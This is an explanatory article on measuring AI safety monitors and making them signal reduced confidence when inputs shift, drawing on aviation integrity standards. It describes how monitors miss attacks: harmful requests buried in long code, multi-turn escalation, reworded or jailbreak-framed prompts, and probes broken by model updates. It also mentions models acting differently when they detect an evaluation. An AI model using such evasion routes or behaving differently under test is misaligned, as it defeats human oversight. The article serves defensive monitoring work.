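# How AI monitoring systems should signal reduced confidence when inputs degrade

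## What it means when a monitor reports nothing

An AI monitor is software that watches an AI system and reports problems, such as a user asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, or a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) making changes that nobody requested. Most of what a monitor checks is harmless, so it usually reports nothing, and the people who rely on it take that as good news. But it also reports nothing when it misses a problem. It may start to miss problems it used to catch if its inputs change after testing, for example because messages get longer, logs arrive with pieces missing, or the developer switches the AI system to a new version of its model. A reduced-confidence status is a separate signal that warns users the monitor may be missing problems, without claiming that any particular problem has occurred.

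### Kinds of monitor

The most familiar kind of monitor is a classifier, a model that developers train on labelled examples to sort text into categories. An input classifier screens what the user sends, and an output classifier screens what the model sends back. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that does both for OpenAI's models in the Azure cloud service. The filter runs each prompt and reply through a set of classification models, which grade the text from safe to high severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A general-purpose language model can do the same job if a developer gives it the message and a fixed instruction to classify it.

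A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long list of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or a fragment of one) as it processes text. The probe computes a single score from them and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed probes that the company now runs in its public products.

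A transcript reviewer is a language model that reads the record of an agent's actions, which is often long, and looks for misbehaviour. In *Wink* (2026), the reviewer reads a coding agent's record so far at fixed intervals and returns two items: a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent has misbehaved, and the name of the misbehaviour. Over five weeks of production traffic, the system detected misbehaviour such as getting stuck in loops or ignoring instructions in 29.2% of about 42,800 records.

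Evaluation suites, unlike most other monitors, usually run before release. A developer gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They add that some models can detect an evaluation and so may behave differently during one. As with any monitor that reports nothing, an evaluation that finds no dangerous behaviour may have missed some.

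### Sensitivity, false alarms and distribution shift

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of real problems it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Machine-learning papers often report the false-negative rate instead of sensitivity; a monitor that misses 10% of problems has a sensitivity of 90%. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. Harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones, so developers may guard most heavily against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues gave errors on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose thresholds for their probes.

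Both numbers depend on the test set as well as the monitor. A monitor with 95% sensitivity caught 95% of the problems in its test set, and that figure carries over to live traffic only if live traffic resembles the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that developers built and tested the monitor on and the inputs it now receives. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a shift as any difference between P, the probability distribution of training inputs, and Q, the distribution of inputs after deployment.

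That definition includes shifts that do not harm performance. Nguyen and colleagues want a warning only when Q differs from P *and* the model does worse on Q. Checking whether it does worse normally requires labels, meaning someone's judgement of which cases were problems, and labels are scarce after deployment. A related term, model drift, refers to the decline in performance itself. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry, gives the example of a fraud detector from before the pandemic, which might perform poorly afterwards because people's shopping patterns had changed.

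### How inputs degrade

Content can differ from the test data in a way that matters to the monitor, and a difference in length alone is enough. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others when it combines them into a score, on data without very long prompts. It missed 9.98% of short attacks (under 10,000 tokens). When the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or in the middle of large amounts of software code, the probe missed 87.88% of them. Its false-alarm rate on very long harmless prompts was 0.0%, so an operator who saw only its alerts would have had no sign of a problem. The long attacks used a different set of requests than the short ones, so comparing the two miss rates doesn't isolate the effect of length. But several other probes missed under 4% of the same long attacks, so the requests were not unusually hard to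 catch.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a simpler probe that scores every token and takes the average. If a harmful request of 100 tokens sits in 900,000 tokens of code, it makes up about one nine-thousandth of the average, so the result is almost entirely the score for the code. That probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. Language models that read the prompt directly can weaken too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, though the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did not weaken.

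Language can have a similar effect. An older version of Microsoft's filter documentation lists the eight languages on which the company trained and tested its main text classifiers, including English, German, Japanese and Portuguese, and warns that quality "might vary" in others. The filter returns the same kind of result for Turkish text as for German, even though Turkish did not get the same testing.

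Content can also go missing before it reaches the monitor. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring, because it is hard to collect a complete record of what a system did when it runs across many machines. For example, if an agent hands part of its work to a helper agent and the helper's log never arrives, the transcript reviewer gets a shorter record with no misbehaviour in it and correctly reports that it found none. Similarly, if a developer cuts old material from a transcript to fit the reviewer's maximum input length, the reviewer can't detect any misbehaviour in the part that was cut.

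The monitored system can also change while the traffic stays the same. Probes are especially vulnerable to this, and Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain why in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. A probe's decision rule refers to positions in one model's activations, and another model can arrange the same information differently even if its activation vectors have the same number of entries. A mismatch in that number would at least cause an error, but without one the old probe runs normally and returns scores that may mean very little.

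Bakker and Louizos's remedy is to describe each message by its distance from a fixed set of reference examples, which gives comparable coordinates in every model. This helps a good deal but doesn't remove the problem. On BeaverTails, one of their two sets of safety prompts, a probe using these coordinates ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 94.9% of the time on its own model. On a different model it did so 86.4% of the time, even after the researchers had picked the probe that transferred best among the other models. They also found that an old probe can fail on a new model that still contains the information it needs, since a probe built for that model would still work well.

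### 100,000 messages a day

How much does a loss of sensitivity matter, and would anyone notice? Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Its sensitivity was 95% in testing, but a shift in the traffic lowers it to 60% and changes nothing else.

| Per day | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 60% |
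|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful messages missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Total alarms | 1,094 | 1,059 |
| Messages cleared | 98,906 | 98,941 |
| Chance that a cleared message is harmful | about 1 in 19,800 | about 1 in 2,470 |

Misses rise from 5 a day to 40, and a message the classifier clears is about eight times as likely to be harmful as before. Yet total alarms, the easiest number to put on a dashboard, fall by only 35, or about 3%. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since it falls only from 99.00% to 98.96%.

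Ordinary variation can hide a drop of 35 alarms. If each harmless message independently has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the daily number of false alarms has a standard deviation of √(99,900 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. A classifier that is working properly would therefore produce 1,059 alarms or fewer on roughly one day in seven. Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, because of events such as weekends and product launches. The drop would stand out in a weekly average if nothing else had changed, but by then about 245 additional harmful messages would have gone through.

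The proviso matters a lot because the false-alarm rate may change. A rise from 1% to 1.035% would cancel the drop. The rate can also fall. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe flagged 0.3% of short harmless prompts and 0.0% of long ones, while the averaging probe flagged 1.05% and 0.5%. A team that saw alarms fall for that reason might well treat the reduction in false alarms as an improvement.

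If people checked every alarm, the number of harmful messages they confirm would fall from 95 a day to 60, which is hard to miss. But either a worse classifier or fewer harmful messages could cause this drop. A classifier that still has its full 95% sensitivity would also catch 60 a day if only 63 were arriving. Telling the two causes apart requires some knowledge of the messages that the classifier cleared, and nobody has checked those.

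### "Nothing found" and "unable to look"

When a reply passes Microsoft's filter, the application that requested it receives the text with code 200, the web's standard code for success. When the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered, and the application again receives the text with code 200. The difference is a "content_filter_error" entry in the filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry. An application that reads only the status code will treat an unscreened reply as one that passed.

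Even that entry covers only a filter that did not run. If a filter runs on a language it handles badly, nothing is recorded there, because no part of the software failed. The output format in *Wink* has a similar gap. It consists of a yes-or-no answer and the name of a misbehaviour, so the reviewer cannot report that the record was incomplete. Such gaps seem to be common. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said that measuring and recording uncertainty in monitoring was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

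A monitor should signal doubtful inputs separately from its ordinary alarm, which directs a reviewer to a particular message. If it used the ordinary alarm for both, a reviewer would open the message, see a harmless question about tax software and close the case as a false alarm, leaving the monitor as weak as before. Loss of sensitivity affects the 98,941 messages a day that no reviewer opens, so the right response is to examine the monitor and perhaps screen again what it has cleared. The signal should prompt people to do that, and whether it needs one status or several depends on what actions are available.

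A monitor's confidence in a single answer cannot serve as this signal. Many classifiers produce a score that developers read as confidence. A score near 0 means the text is almost certainly harmless, and one near 0.5 means it could go either way. Sensitivity describes performance over many cases, and it can be very low even when the individual scores look confident. In the averaging probe, the more harmless code surrounds a harmful request, the closer the score gets to the score for plain code. If the probe rates plain code as clearly harmless, it will give the same rating to an attack buried in enough of it.

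A cascade saves money by having a cheap probe settle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a larger language model. Kramár and colleagues' cascade clears messages that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Passing on just 8% of messages gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. That cascade used a probe that copes with long prompts. With the averaging probe in its place, the cascade would clear a long attack that scored below the lower threshold without sending it to the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed only 6.06% of the long attacks in the same tests.

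## Testing where a monitor loses sensitivity

Developers can find many of these weaknesses before a monitor goes live. They can list the ways live inputs might differ from the original test set, test the monitor on each difference separately, and publish the sensitivity they measure. The results define the monitor's operating conditions, which are the range of inputs and settings for which its measured sensitivity holds. For the classifier that screens 100,000 messages a day, the published conditions might be as short as "English messages of up to 10,000 tokens, current version of the model".

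Tests should cover at least the length, language, topic and format of inputs, and the version of the watched model. Developers should add anything that an upcoming product change will affect. For example, a feature that lets users upload files will bring longer messages and new formats on the day it launches.

### AUROC

Most studies of distribution shift report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a monitor's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful message scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking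 gives 100%. Papers often drop the percent sign.

Bakker and Louizos used AUROC to measure how well probes transfer between safety datasets. BeaverTails is a curated collection of prompts, while Toxic-chat comes from real conversations. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 96.5 on BeaverTails and 88.6 on Toxic-chat. Probes trained on BeaverTails scored only 72.7 on Toxic-chat, while those trained on Toxic-chat scored 83.9 on BeaverTails, a difference that the average of 78.3 hides.

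Distribution shift doesn't explain all of the gap between 72.7 on Toxic-chat and 83.9 on BeaverTails, because Toxic-chat is harder even for probes trained on it. Compared with probes trained on the test dataset, probes trained on other data scored 15.9 points lower on Toxic-chat and 12.6 points lower on BeaverTails. These losses differ by only 3.3 points, while the raw scores differ by 11.2. A low score in a new condition is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a monitor built for that condition would score.

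### Why a held-out sample misses the loss

Developers usually test a classifier on a random sample of the data held out from training. The held-out messages are new to the classifier, but they come from the same sources as the training messages and have the same mix of lengths, languages and formatting. If the classifier has learned to rely on a quirk of the collection that correlates with the right answer, it will do just as well with that quirk on the held-out sample.

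In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much worse a probe performs on datasets left out of its training. Fomin pooled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The probe's AUROC was 99.7 on held-out prompts from datasets it had trained on. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, and the AUROC fell to 91.2. On the six datasets with an official test sample, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

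Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the source dataset from the same kind of activations, and it was right 89% of the time. Standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources did not eliminate the gap.

Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, describes such a quirk from a text classification contest. One task was to tell human solutions from AI-written ones, and a useful clue in the training data was the heading "Final Answer:", which the model DeepSeek-R1 tends to write. Condrey reports that the heading appeared in 93.6% of the training examples and none of the test examples. A random sample held out from the training data would have contained it at about the same rate as the rest, so it would have looked like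 an excellent clue.

The contest also had a safety task, in which classifiers labelled an AI model's step-by-step reasoning as safe or unsafe. Condrey's fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, had a macro F1 score of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the test. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct, and macro F1 is the average for the two classes. A coin flip would score about 0.5 if the classes were equally common.

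A simple word-frequency classifier fell too, from 0.793 to 0.500, but it finished ahead of XLM-RoBERTa. A developer who had picked the winner in validation would have picked the weaker of the two. (Condrey writes that the validation winner came last in the test, although two other methods in his own table did worse.)

The training records had 40 to 56 steps and were all in one language. The test records averaged 5 steps and came in more than 15 languages. Because length and language changed together, a developer can't tell from the result how much each one hurt the monitor's performance, or which to fix.

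### Changing one condition at a time

The cleanest test is to take cases with known labels and change one property that doesn't affect the label. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, did roughly this by changing the wording of requests. They assembled 2,248 reworded requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. Many of the harmful ones use slang, misspellings or a persuasive justification, and some of the harmless ones contain a violent-sounding word or two. Another 600, half of them harmless, are framed elaborately, like a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals.

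The researchers tested several kinds of monitor on 15 language models. One was Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones. Another was a word-frequency classifier, which counts words and pairs of words, gives rare ones more weight and doesn't use activations. On held-out prompts from familiar sources, every activation-based monitor had an AUROC of at least 99.8, and the word-frequency classifier had 96 to 98. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a median of 62 and the word-frequency classifier had 75, outperforming Latent Guard on all 15 models.

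Latent Guard reached only 65 even when trained on 2,000 examples of each class, the same number as the word-frequency classifier, instead of the 100 in its published recipe. Ordinary linear probes reached about 81, so the result doesn't show that every monitor that reads activations performs this poorly. However, the probes did no better than classifiers that read a general-purpose numerical summary of the text.

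Rewording prompts with slang, misspellings and similar changes lowered Latent Guard's score by 8 points when it had 100 training examples of each class, but by only 2 points when it had 2,000. Adding persuasive justifications lowered the score by 10 to 37 points, depending on the model, and more training data did not remove the loss. A single test of all reworded prompts would not have shown that more data can solve the first problem but not the second.

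The production probes for Gemini are the best example of a monitor losing sensitivity on long inputs. The attention probe that missed most long attacks was trained only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues also left long prompts out of the validation data they used to set its threshold, so nothing before the final test could have revealed the problem. Even in the final test, the problem was hidden by the overall error, a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The overall error was 3.53% for this probe and 2.64% for the probe the team selected for further work, which missed only 3.03% of the long attacks.

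The selected probe was also trained only on short prompts. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and reports the highest one. A harmful request of 100 tokens fills many windows, so the amount of code around it makes no difference. The original attention probe did even better when trained on long prompts, missing 1.34% of long attacks, but that training was 22 times as expensive.

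Neither remedy helped much with conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several messages. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, compared with 8.58% of short ones, and the probe with long training data missed 29.34%. The training data already included multi-turn attacks. A developer who fixed only the weakness on long prompts would still have a monitor that misses more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks.

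Bakker and Louizos tested how prompt format affects probes, using trivia questions rather than safety data. Their probes predicted the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from a model's activations. When the researchers shortened the usual prompt but kept the questions and models the same, standard probes lost 11.1 points of AUROC on average. Their sensitivity at a 10% false-alarm rate fell by 23.7 points.

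Language is harder to isolate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety classifier, warns that English benchmarks "cannot certify that the learned boundary transfers across languages". Its developers therefore also tested the classifier on an existing benchmark of about 29,000 prompts and replies in 17 languages, translated from English safety data. Translation changes the language but keeps the request the same, as a one-condition test requires. But Turkish speakers don't write like translated English, so a developer should add some messages written by native speakers. The developer should also name the languages tested, since even a large collection can cover few of them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes a collection of 75,000 prompts that covers just five languages, all of them European and well supplied with training data.

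A monitor also needs a new test when the model it watches is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then quantized the models (stored their numbers at lower precision) or fine-tuned them (trained them further on new examples) and ran the old probes on the results. Depending on the method, AUROC fell by 5 or more points, which Duan counted as a big drop, in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests after quantization and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning.

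The type of monitor also mattered. Over the same updates, probes for personal data had a big drop in 57.1% of tests, compared with 7.9% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. So a developer who has checked one probe after an update can't assume that the others are fine. Duan repaired the damaged probes he selected for a follow-up test by realigning the activations, without new labels.

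### Sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUROC is useful for comparing studies, but it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose. In Duan's tests, the median probe for harmful requests lost only 2.4 points of AUROC after an update but 10 points of sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate. Probes for high-stakes situations lost 1.4 points of AUROC and 11.7 points of sensitivity.

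Fixing the false-alarm rate also changes the comparison between Latent Guard and the word-frequency classifier. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the watched model refused, typically about 4.5%. With equal training data, both monitors then caught about 24% of the reworded harmful prompts, even though Latent Guard had an AUROC of 65 and the word-frequency classifier had 75. The word-frequency classifier's advantage was at higher false-alarm rates, which an operator would probably not accept.

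Sensitivity is misleading without a false-alarm rate. One of the probe variants that Kramár and colleagues tried caught every long attack, but it also flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts. A monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate only because it rarely flags anything. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accounts for this by highlighting the best false-alarm rates only among models that catch at least half of the harmful cases.

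The developer also has to decide which harmless cases to use when measuring the false-alarm rate. When Mishra and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold on harmless requests that merely sound alarming, the probe then flagged 59% of the harmless requests with jailbreak-style framing. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, avoid this problem by comparing the malicious prompts from every dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. They also report each dataset separately, which shows drops that an average can hide. In one experiment, they ended every message with an instruction to read carefully before applying the probe. The average AUROC over nine datasets barely changed, but on one it fell from 83 to 63.

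A shared pool makes the conditions comparable, but it can't show whether the monitor raises more false alarms on, for example, Turkish messages. To test this, the developer can set the threshold once, on ordinary harmless traffic, and then measure both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate in each condition. These figures show how the monitor will perform in use. The developer can then adjust the threshold separately for each condition to give a 1% false-alarm rate, and measure sensitivity again. This requires many harmless cases in each condition, since 1% of 200 is only two messages.

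### A table for the running example

Suppose the developer of the classifier that screens 100,000 messages a day follows this procedure. The classifier reads both the user's message and the model's reply. It has a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on short English messages, and the tests produce these results:

| Condition | False-alarm rate at current threshold | Sensitivity at current threshold | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms |
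|---|---|---|---|
| Short English messages | 1.0% | 95% | 95% |
| Messages over 10,000 tokens | 0.4% | 60% | 68% |
| Turkish | 3.0% | 90% | 78% |
| Chemistry topics | 1.2% | 93% | 92% |
| Pasted logs and tables | 1.1% | 92% | 91% |
| Next version of the model | unknown | unknown | unknown |

At the current threshold, the classifier catches nearly as large a share of harmful messages in Turkish as in English, but only by flagging three times as many harmless ones. At an equal false-alarm rate, it catches 78% of harmful Turkish messages. For long messages, part of the lost sensitivity comes from the threshold being too high. Lowering it for them would recover 8 points but cause more false alarms, and recovering the rest would require a better classifier.

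Suppose that of the 100 harmful messages a day, 90 are short and in English, 4 are long, and 2 fall into each of the other three tested conditions. Overall sensitivity is then about 93%, which would look reassuring on its own. If a new file-upload feature turns 40 of the short messages into long ones, overall sensitivity drops to about 79%, even though the classifier and the numbers in the table haven't changed. Someone would need the table, not just the overall figure, to predict this drop before the feature launches.

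### Conditions that nobody has tested

The last row is marked "unknown" because the new version isn't ready for testing. Leaving the row out, or assuming that the new version will behave like the current one, would lead users to rely on a figure that nobody has measured.

Published accuracy losses vary too much to estimate a monitor's loss without testing it. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Results from a closely related model aren't a safe guide either, as the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite on long attacks showed.

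An unknown entry also calls for different work than a poor one. A developer who sees a measured 60% for long messages can start to repair the fault or send those messages to another monitor. If the entry is unknown, the developer must first run the test. Until then, the condition lies outside the monitor's operating conditions, however well the monitor does elsewhere.

Combinations of conditions need testing too. The table has a row for long messages and a row for Turkish, but none for long messages in Turkish, where the two losses of sensitivity might overlap or compound. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, more than most teams will test. Teams can start with the combinations that are common in live traffic or that would do the most harm if the monitor missed them, and record its sensitivity for the rest as unknown. Nobody will think of every condition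 in advance, so the monitor will also need alarms for unfamiliar inputs once it is live.

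## Setting the limit at which a monitor must declare itself unreliable

Once a developer has measured a monitor's sensitivity, someone has to decide how low it may fall before people must stop relying on the monitor, and how strong the evidence must be, since nobody can observe sensitivity directly on live traffic. Aviation has the most developed answer to both questions. A pilot descending through cloud on satellite navigation can't see how far off the position is, so the equipment calculates how large the error might be and withdraws the guidance if it could be too large.

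### How a receiver checks its own position

A GPS receiver works out its distance from each satellite from the time the signal takes to arrive. It needs four distances because it must solve for four unknowns: the three coordinates of its position and the error of its clock. With only four, it can't detect a bad one, because it will find a wrong position that fits them all. An expert panel of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported in about 2010 that GPS had roughly three major faults a year, many of them from a satellite's clock, and that GPS itself might not detect one for several hours.

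Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses extra satellites to catch these faults. The receiver finds the position that best fits all its measured distances to the satellites, then compares each measurement with the distance expected from that position. It combines the differences into a single number and alerts the pilot if the number exceeds a threshold, which engineers set so that false alerts are rare.

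Suppose the receiver picks up five satellites and one measured distance is 300 metres too long. Leaving out each satellite in turn gives five groups of four, which lead to different positions, so at least one measurement must be wrong. But each group fits its own position perfectly, so the receiver can't identify the faulty satellite. With six satellites there are six groups of five, and only the group without the faulty satellite is consistent. The receiver can then drop that satellite and continue with the other five.

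RAIM tests whether the measurements agree, so it can miss errors that leave them consistent but wrong. The FAA panel gives the example of an error in the data on the Earth's orientation, which would in effect rotate the planet beneath the satellites. The distances would still agree, but on the wrong position. Comparing AI monitors only with each other has the same weakness. Three probes trained on short prompts might all score a long attack as harmless, so their agreement wouldn't be a reason to trust them.

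Satellite-based augmentation instead checks GPS signals at ground stations whose positions are precisely known, so it can calculate the error in each signal. It sends aircraft corrections, and bounds on the remaining error, through geostationary satellites. The US system, WAAS, has operated since 2003, and a European one, EGNOS, covers most of Europe. For an AI monitor, test cases with known labels serve the same purpose as the ground stations.

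### The protection level and the alert limit

Even with corrections, the receiver can't measure its actual error. Instead, it uses the error bounds for the signals and the arrangement of the satellites to calculate a protection level, which the error should almost never exceed. It then compares the protection level with the alert limit, the largest error allowed for the planned manoeuvre. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) defines the service as unavailable when the protection level exceeds the alert limit.

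The European document treats the error as normally distributed and gives a typical risk of one in ten million that the error exceeds the bound, which puts the bound at 5.33 standard deviations. If the vertical error has a standard deviation of 4 metres, the protection level is about 21 metres, and an approach with an alert limit of 35 metres can go ahead. If a solar storm doubles the standard deviation to 8 metres, the protection level rises to about 43 metres and the approach becomes unavailable.

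The actual error at that moment might be only 2 metres. Even during the storm, it would exceed 35 metres about once in 80,000 times. But that is more than a hundred times as often as the rule permits, and the pilot cannot tell whether this is one of those times.

*The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes a plot that engineers use to check this rule after the fact. They record data at a known position and plot the actual error against the protection level. A point with a protection level above the alert limit counts as unavailable, whatever the error was. The dangerous points are those where the error was above the alert limit but the protection level was below it, because a pilot would have relied on the guidance.

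### The requirements for LPV-200

LPV-200 is a type of approach in which satellites guide the aircraft, both horizontally and vertically, to 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the ground. The European document lists the requirements that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets for it:

| Requirement | LPV-200 |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 35 m |
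| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Permitted probability of an unwarned error | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Permitted probability of losing the service | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |

An error is unwarned if it exceeds the alert limit and the pilot receives no warning within the time to alert. The FAA panel used the same vertical limit and six seconds, and allotted half the permitted probability to vertical errors. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, a joint US and European document on a more advanced form of RAIM, also gives 35 metres and six seconds.

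These limits depend on what the aircraft is doing. Over the ocean, the horizontal alert limit is 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) and the time to alert is five minutes. APV-I, a less demanding type of approach with vertical guidance, has a vertical limit of 50 metres and a time to alert of 10 seconds. A receiver with a vertical protection level of 43 metres can therefore support APV-I but not LPV-200. An AI monitor likewise needs a separate limit for each use. A classifier that is too weak to be the only barrier to dangerous chemistry advice might still be good enough to estimate whether spam is becoming more common.

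### A lower bound on sensitivity

For an AI monitor, the minimum acceptable sensitivity replaces the alert limit, and a lower bound on sensitivity replaces the protection level. Because higher sensitivity is better, whereas larger errors are worse, the monitor should show a reduced-confidence status when the lower bound falls below the minimum, rather than when it exceeds it.

Suppose the operator of the classifier that screens 100,000 messages a day sets a minimum of 80%. A team gives the classifier 60 messages that it knows to be harmful, and the classifier catches 54. The best estimate of its sensitivity is 90%, but a weaker classifier could have been lucky. If the true sensitivity is *s* and the results are independent, the probability of catching at least 54 is

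P(54 or more) = Σ C(60, *k*) × *s*^*k* × (1 − *s*)^(60 − *k*), summed from *k* = 54 to 60,

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages out of 60. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *s* that makes this probability exactly 5%. That value is 81.2%, so the classifier passes. A classifier with a sensitivity of exactly 80% would do this well only 3% of the time.

If the classifier catches 50, its estimated sensitivity is 83%, which is above the minimum. However, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch 50 or more about 32% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the true sensitivity is above 80%. The lower bound is 73.4%, so the monitor should show reduced confidence.

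| Caught out of 60 | Estimated sensitivity | Lower bound | Result with a minimum of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 95.0% | 87.6% | Pass |
| 54 | 90.0% | 81.2% | Pass |
| 53 | 88.3% | 79.2% | Reduced confidence |
| 50 | 83.3% | 73.4% | Reduced confidence |

A classifier that catches ten out of ten also fails, because its lower bound is only 74%. Similarly, a receiver that picks up only a few badly placed satellites has a high protection level even if every signal is sound. In both cases there is too little evidence to justify relying on the system.

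The 95% standard is lenient compared with aviation's. If the team wanted a lower bound with only a one-in-ten-million chance of being too high, even 60 catches out of 60 would give a bound of just 76%. That standard would be excessive for most AI monitors. Pullen, Walter and Enge (2011) argue in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* that even in satellite navigation, users outside aviation don't need such conservative error bounds, and would get smaller ones and better availability without them.

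### Why an average isn't enough

The team also has to decide which messages the 60 test cases should represent. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, explain that the limit on unwarned errors applies to every aircraft approach individually, so extra protection at one place or time can't make up for too little at another.

Tossaint and colleagues show that the usual plot, which uses every satellite in view, can hide a bad signal among several good ones. On one day in the Canary Islands, this kind of plot showed no errors above the protection level for an experimental version of EGNOS. When they plotted every possible combination of satellites, a huge number of combinations had errors above that level. An aircraft that had lost track of a few satellites could have been using one of those combinations.

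The example classifier catches only 60% of harmful messages over 10,000 tokens. It would probably still pass a test that drew its cases in proportion to traffic, because only two or three of the 60 cases would be that long. The team should calculate a separate bound for long messages and have the classifier signal reduced confidence only for them.

It can't do this for every conceivable condition. Walter and colleagues let engineers average over a dangerous condition if it is rare and random, but not if they could observe it or if it is linked to how users behave. Under this rule, engineers may not average over message length, because software can count tokens and attackers who discover that long messages get through will send more of them.

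### Time to alert

The time to alert starts when the system goes out of tolerance and ends when the user's equipment gives the warning. It therefore includes time spent collecting evidence and any delay in passing on the warning. For an AI monitor, the time to alert should start when sensitivity falls below the minimum, even if nobody finds out until later.

The operator can derive the maximum time to alert from the harm that accumulates before the warning. When the example classifier's sensitivity falls from 95% to 60%, it misses 35 more harmful messages a day. If the operator can accept at most 10 additional misses before the warning, the time to alert must be less than seven hours.

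A daily test can't meet that requirement, and may not even give a warning within a day. Suppose the team spreads its 60 test cases evenly over the day and calculates the bound at midnight. A loss that begins at 10 p.m. affects only the last five cases, so the classifier will catch about 55 of the 60 and probably pass. The warning will come at the following midnight, 26 hours after the loss began. By then the classifier will have missed about 38 additional harmful messages. Calculating the bound more often would shorten the delay, if the team can run enough test cases per hour.

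### The cost in availability

A strict rule will sometimes flag a monitor that is working well enough. If the classifier's true sensitivity is 90%, well above the minimum, it will catch fewer than 54 of 60 test cases about 39% of the time. Users who see the warning two days out of five will have trouble taking it seriously. At a true sensitivity of 95%, the classifier will fail about 3% of tests. With 240 test cases instead of 60, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% would fail less than 1% of the time.

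Aviation limits these interruptions explicitly. The FAA panel allowed the receiver's own checks to cause a false alert with a probability of 4 in a million per 15 seconds, half of ICAO's allowance for loss of service from all causes. An AI team could set a similar limit, such as a 1% chance that a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% fails a test. That limit, the minimum sensitivity of 80% and the confidence level of 95% together determine how many test cases the team needs.

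When the two goals conflict, aviation gives up availability first. Solar storms in October 2023 made EGNOS unavailable in parts of Europe for limited periods, but the European Union reports no case in which the error exceeded the alert limit without a timely warning. It also acknowledges that EGNOS doesn't meet ICAO's limit on interruptions. Even in the core of the service area, the commitment is only to keep the risk of an interruption below 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds, compared with ICAO's limit of 8 in a million. ICAO's guidance lets national authorities approve approaches anyway if they take precautions, such as not letting airlines plan flights on satellite navigation alone, but the limit on unwarned errors stays the same.

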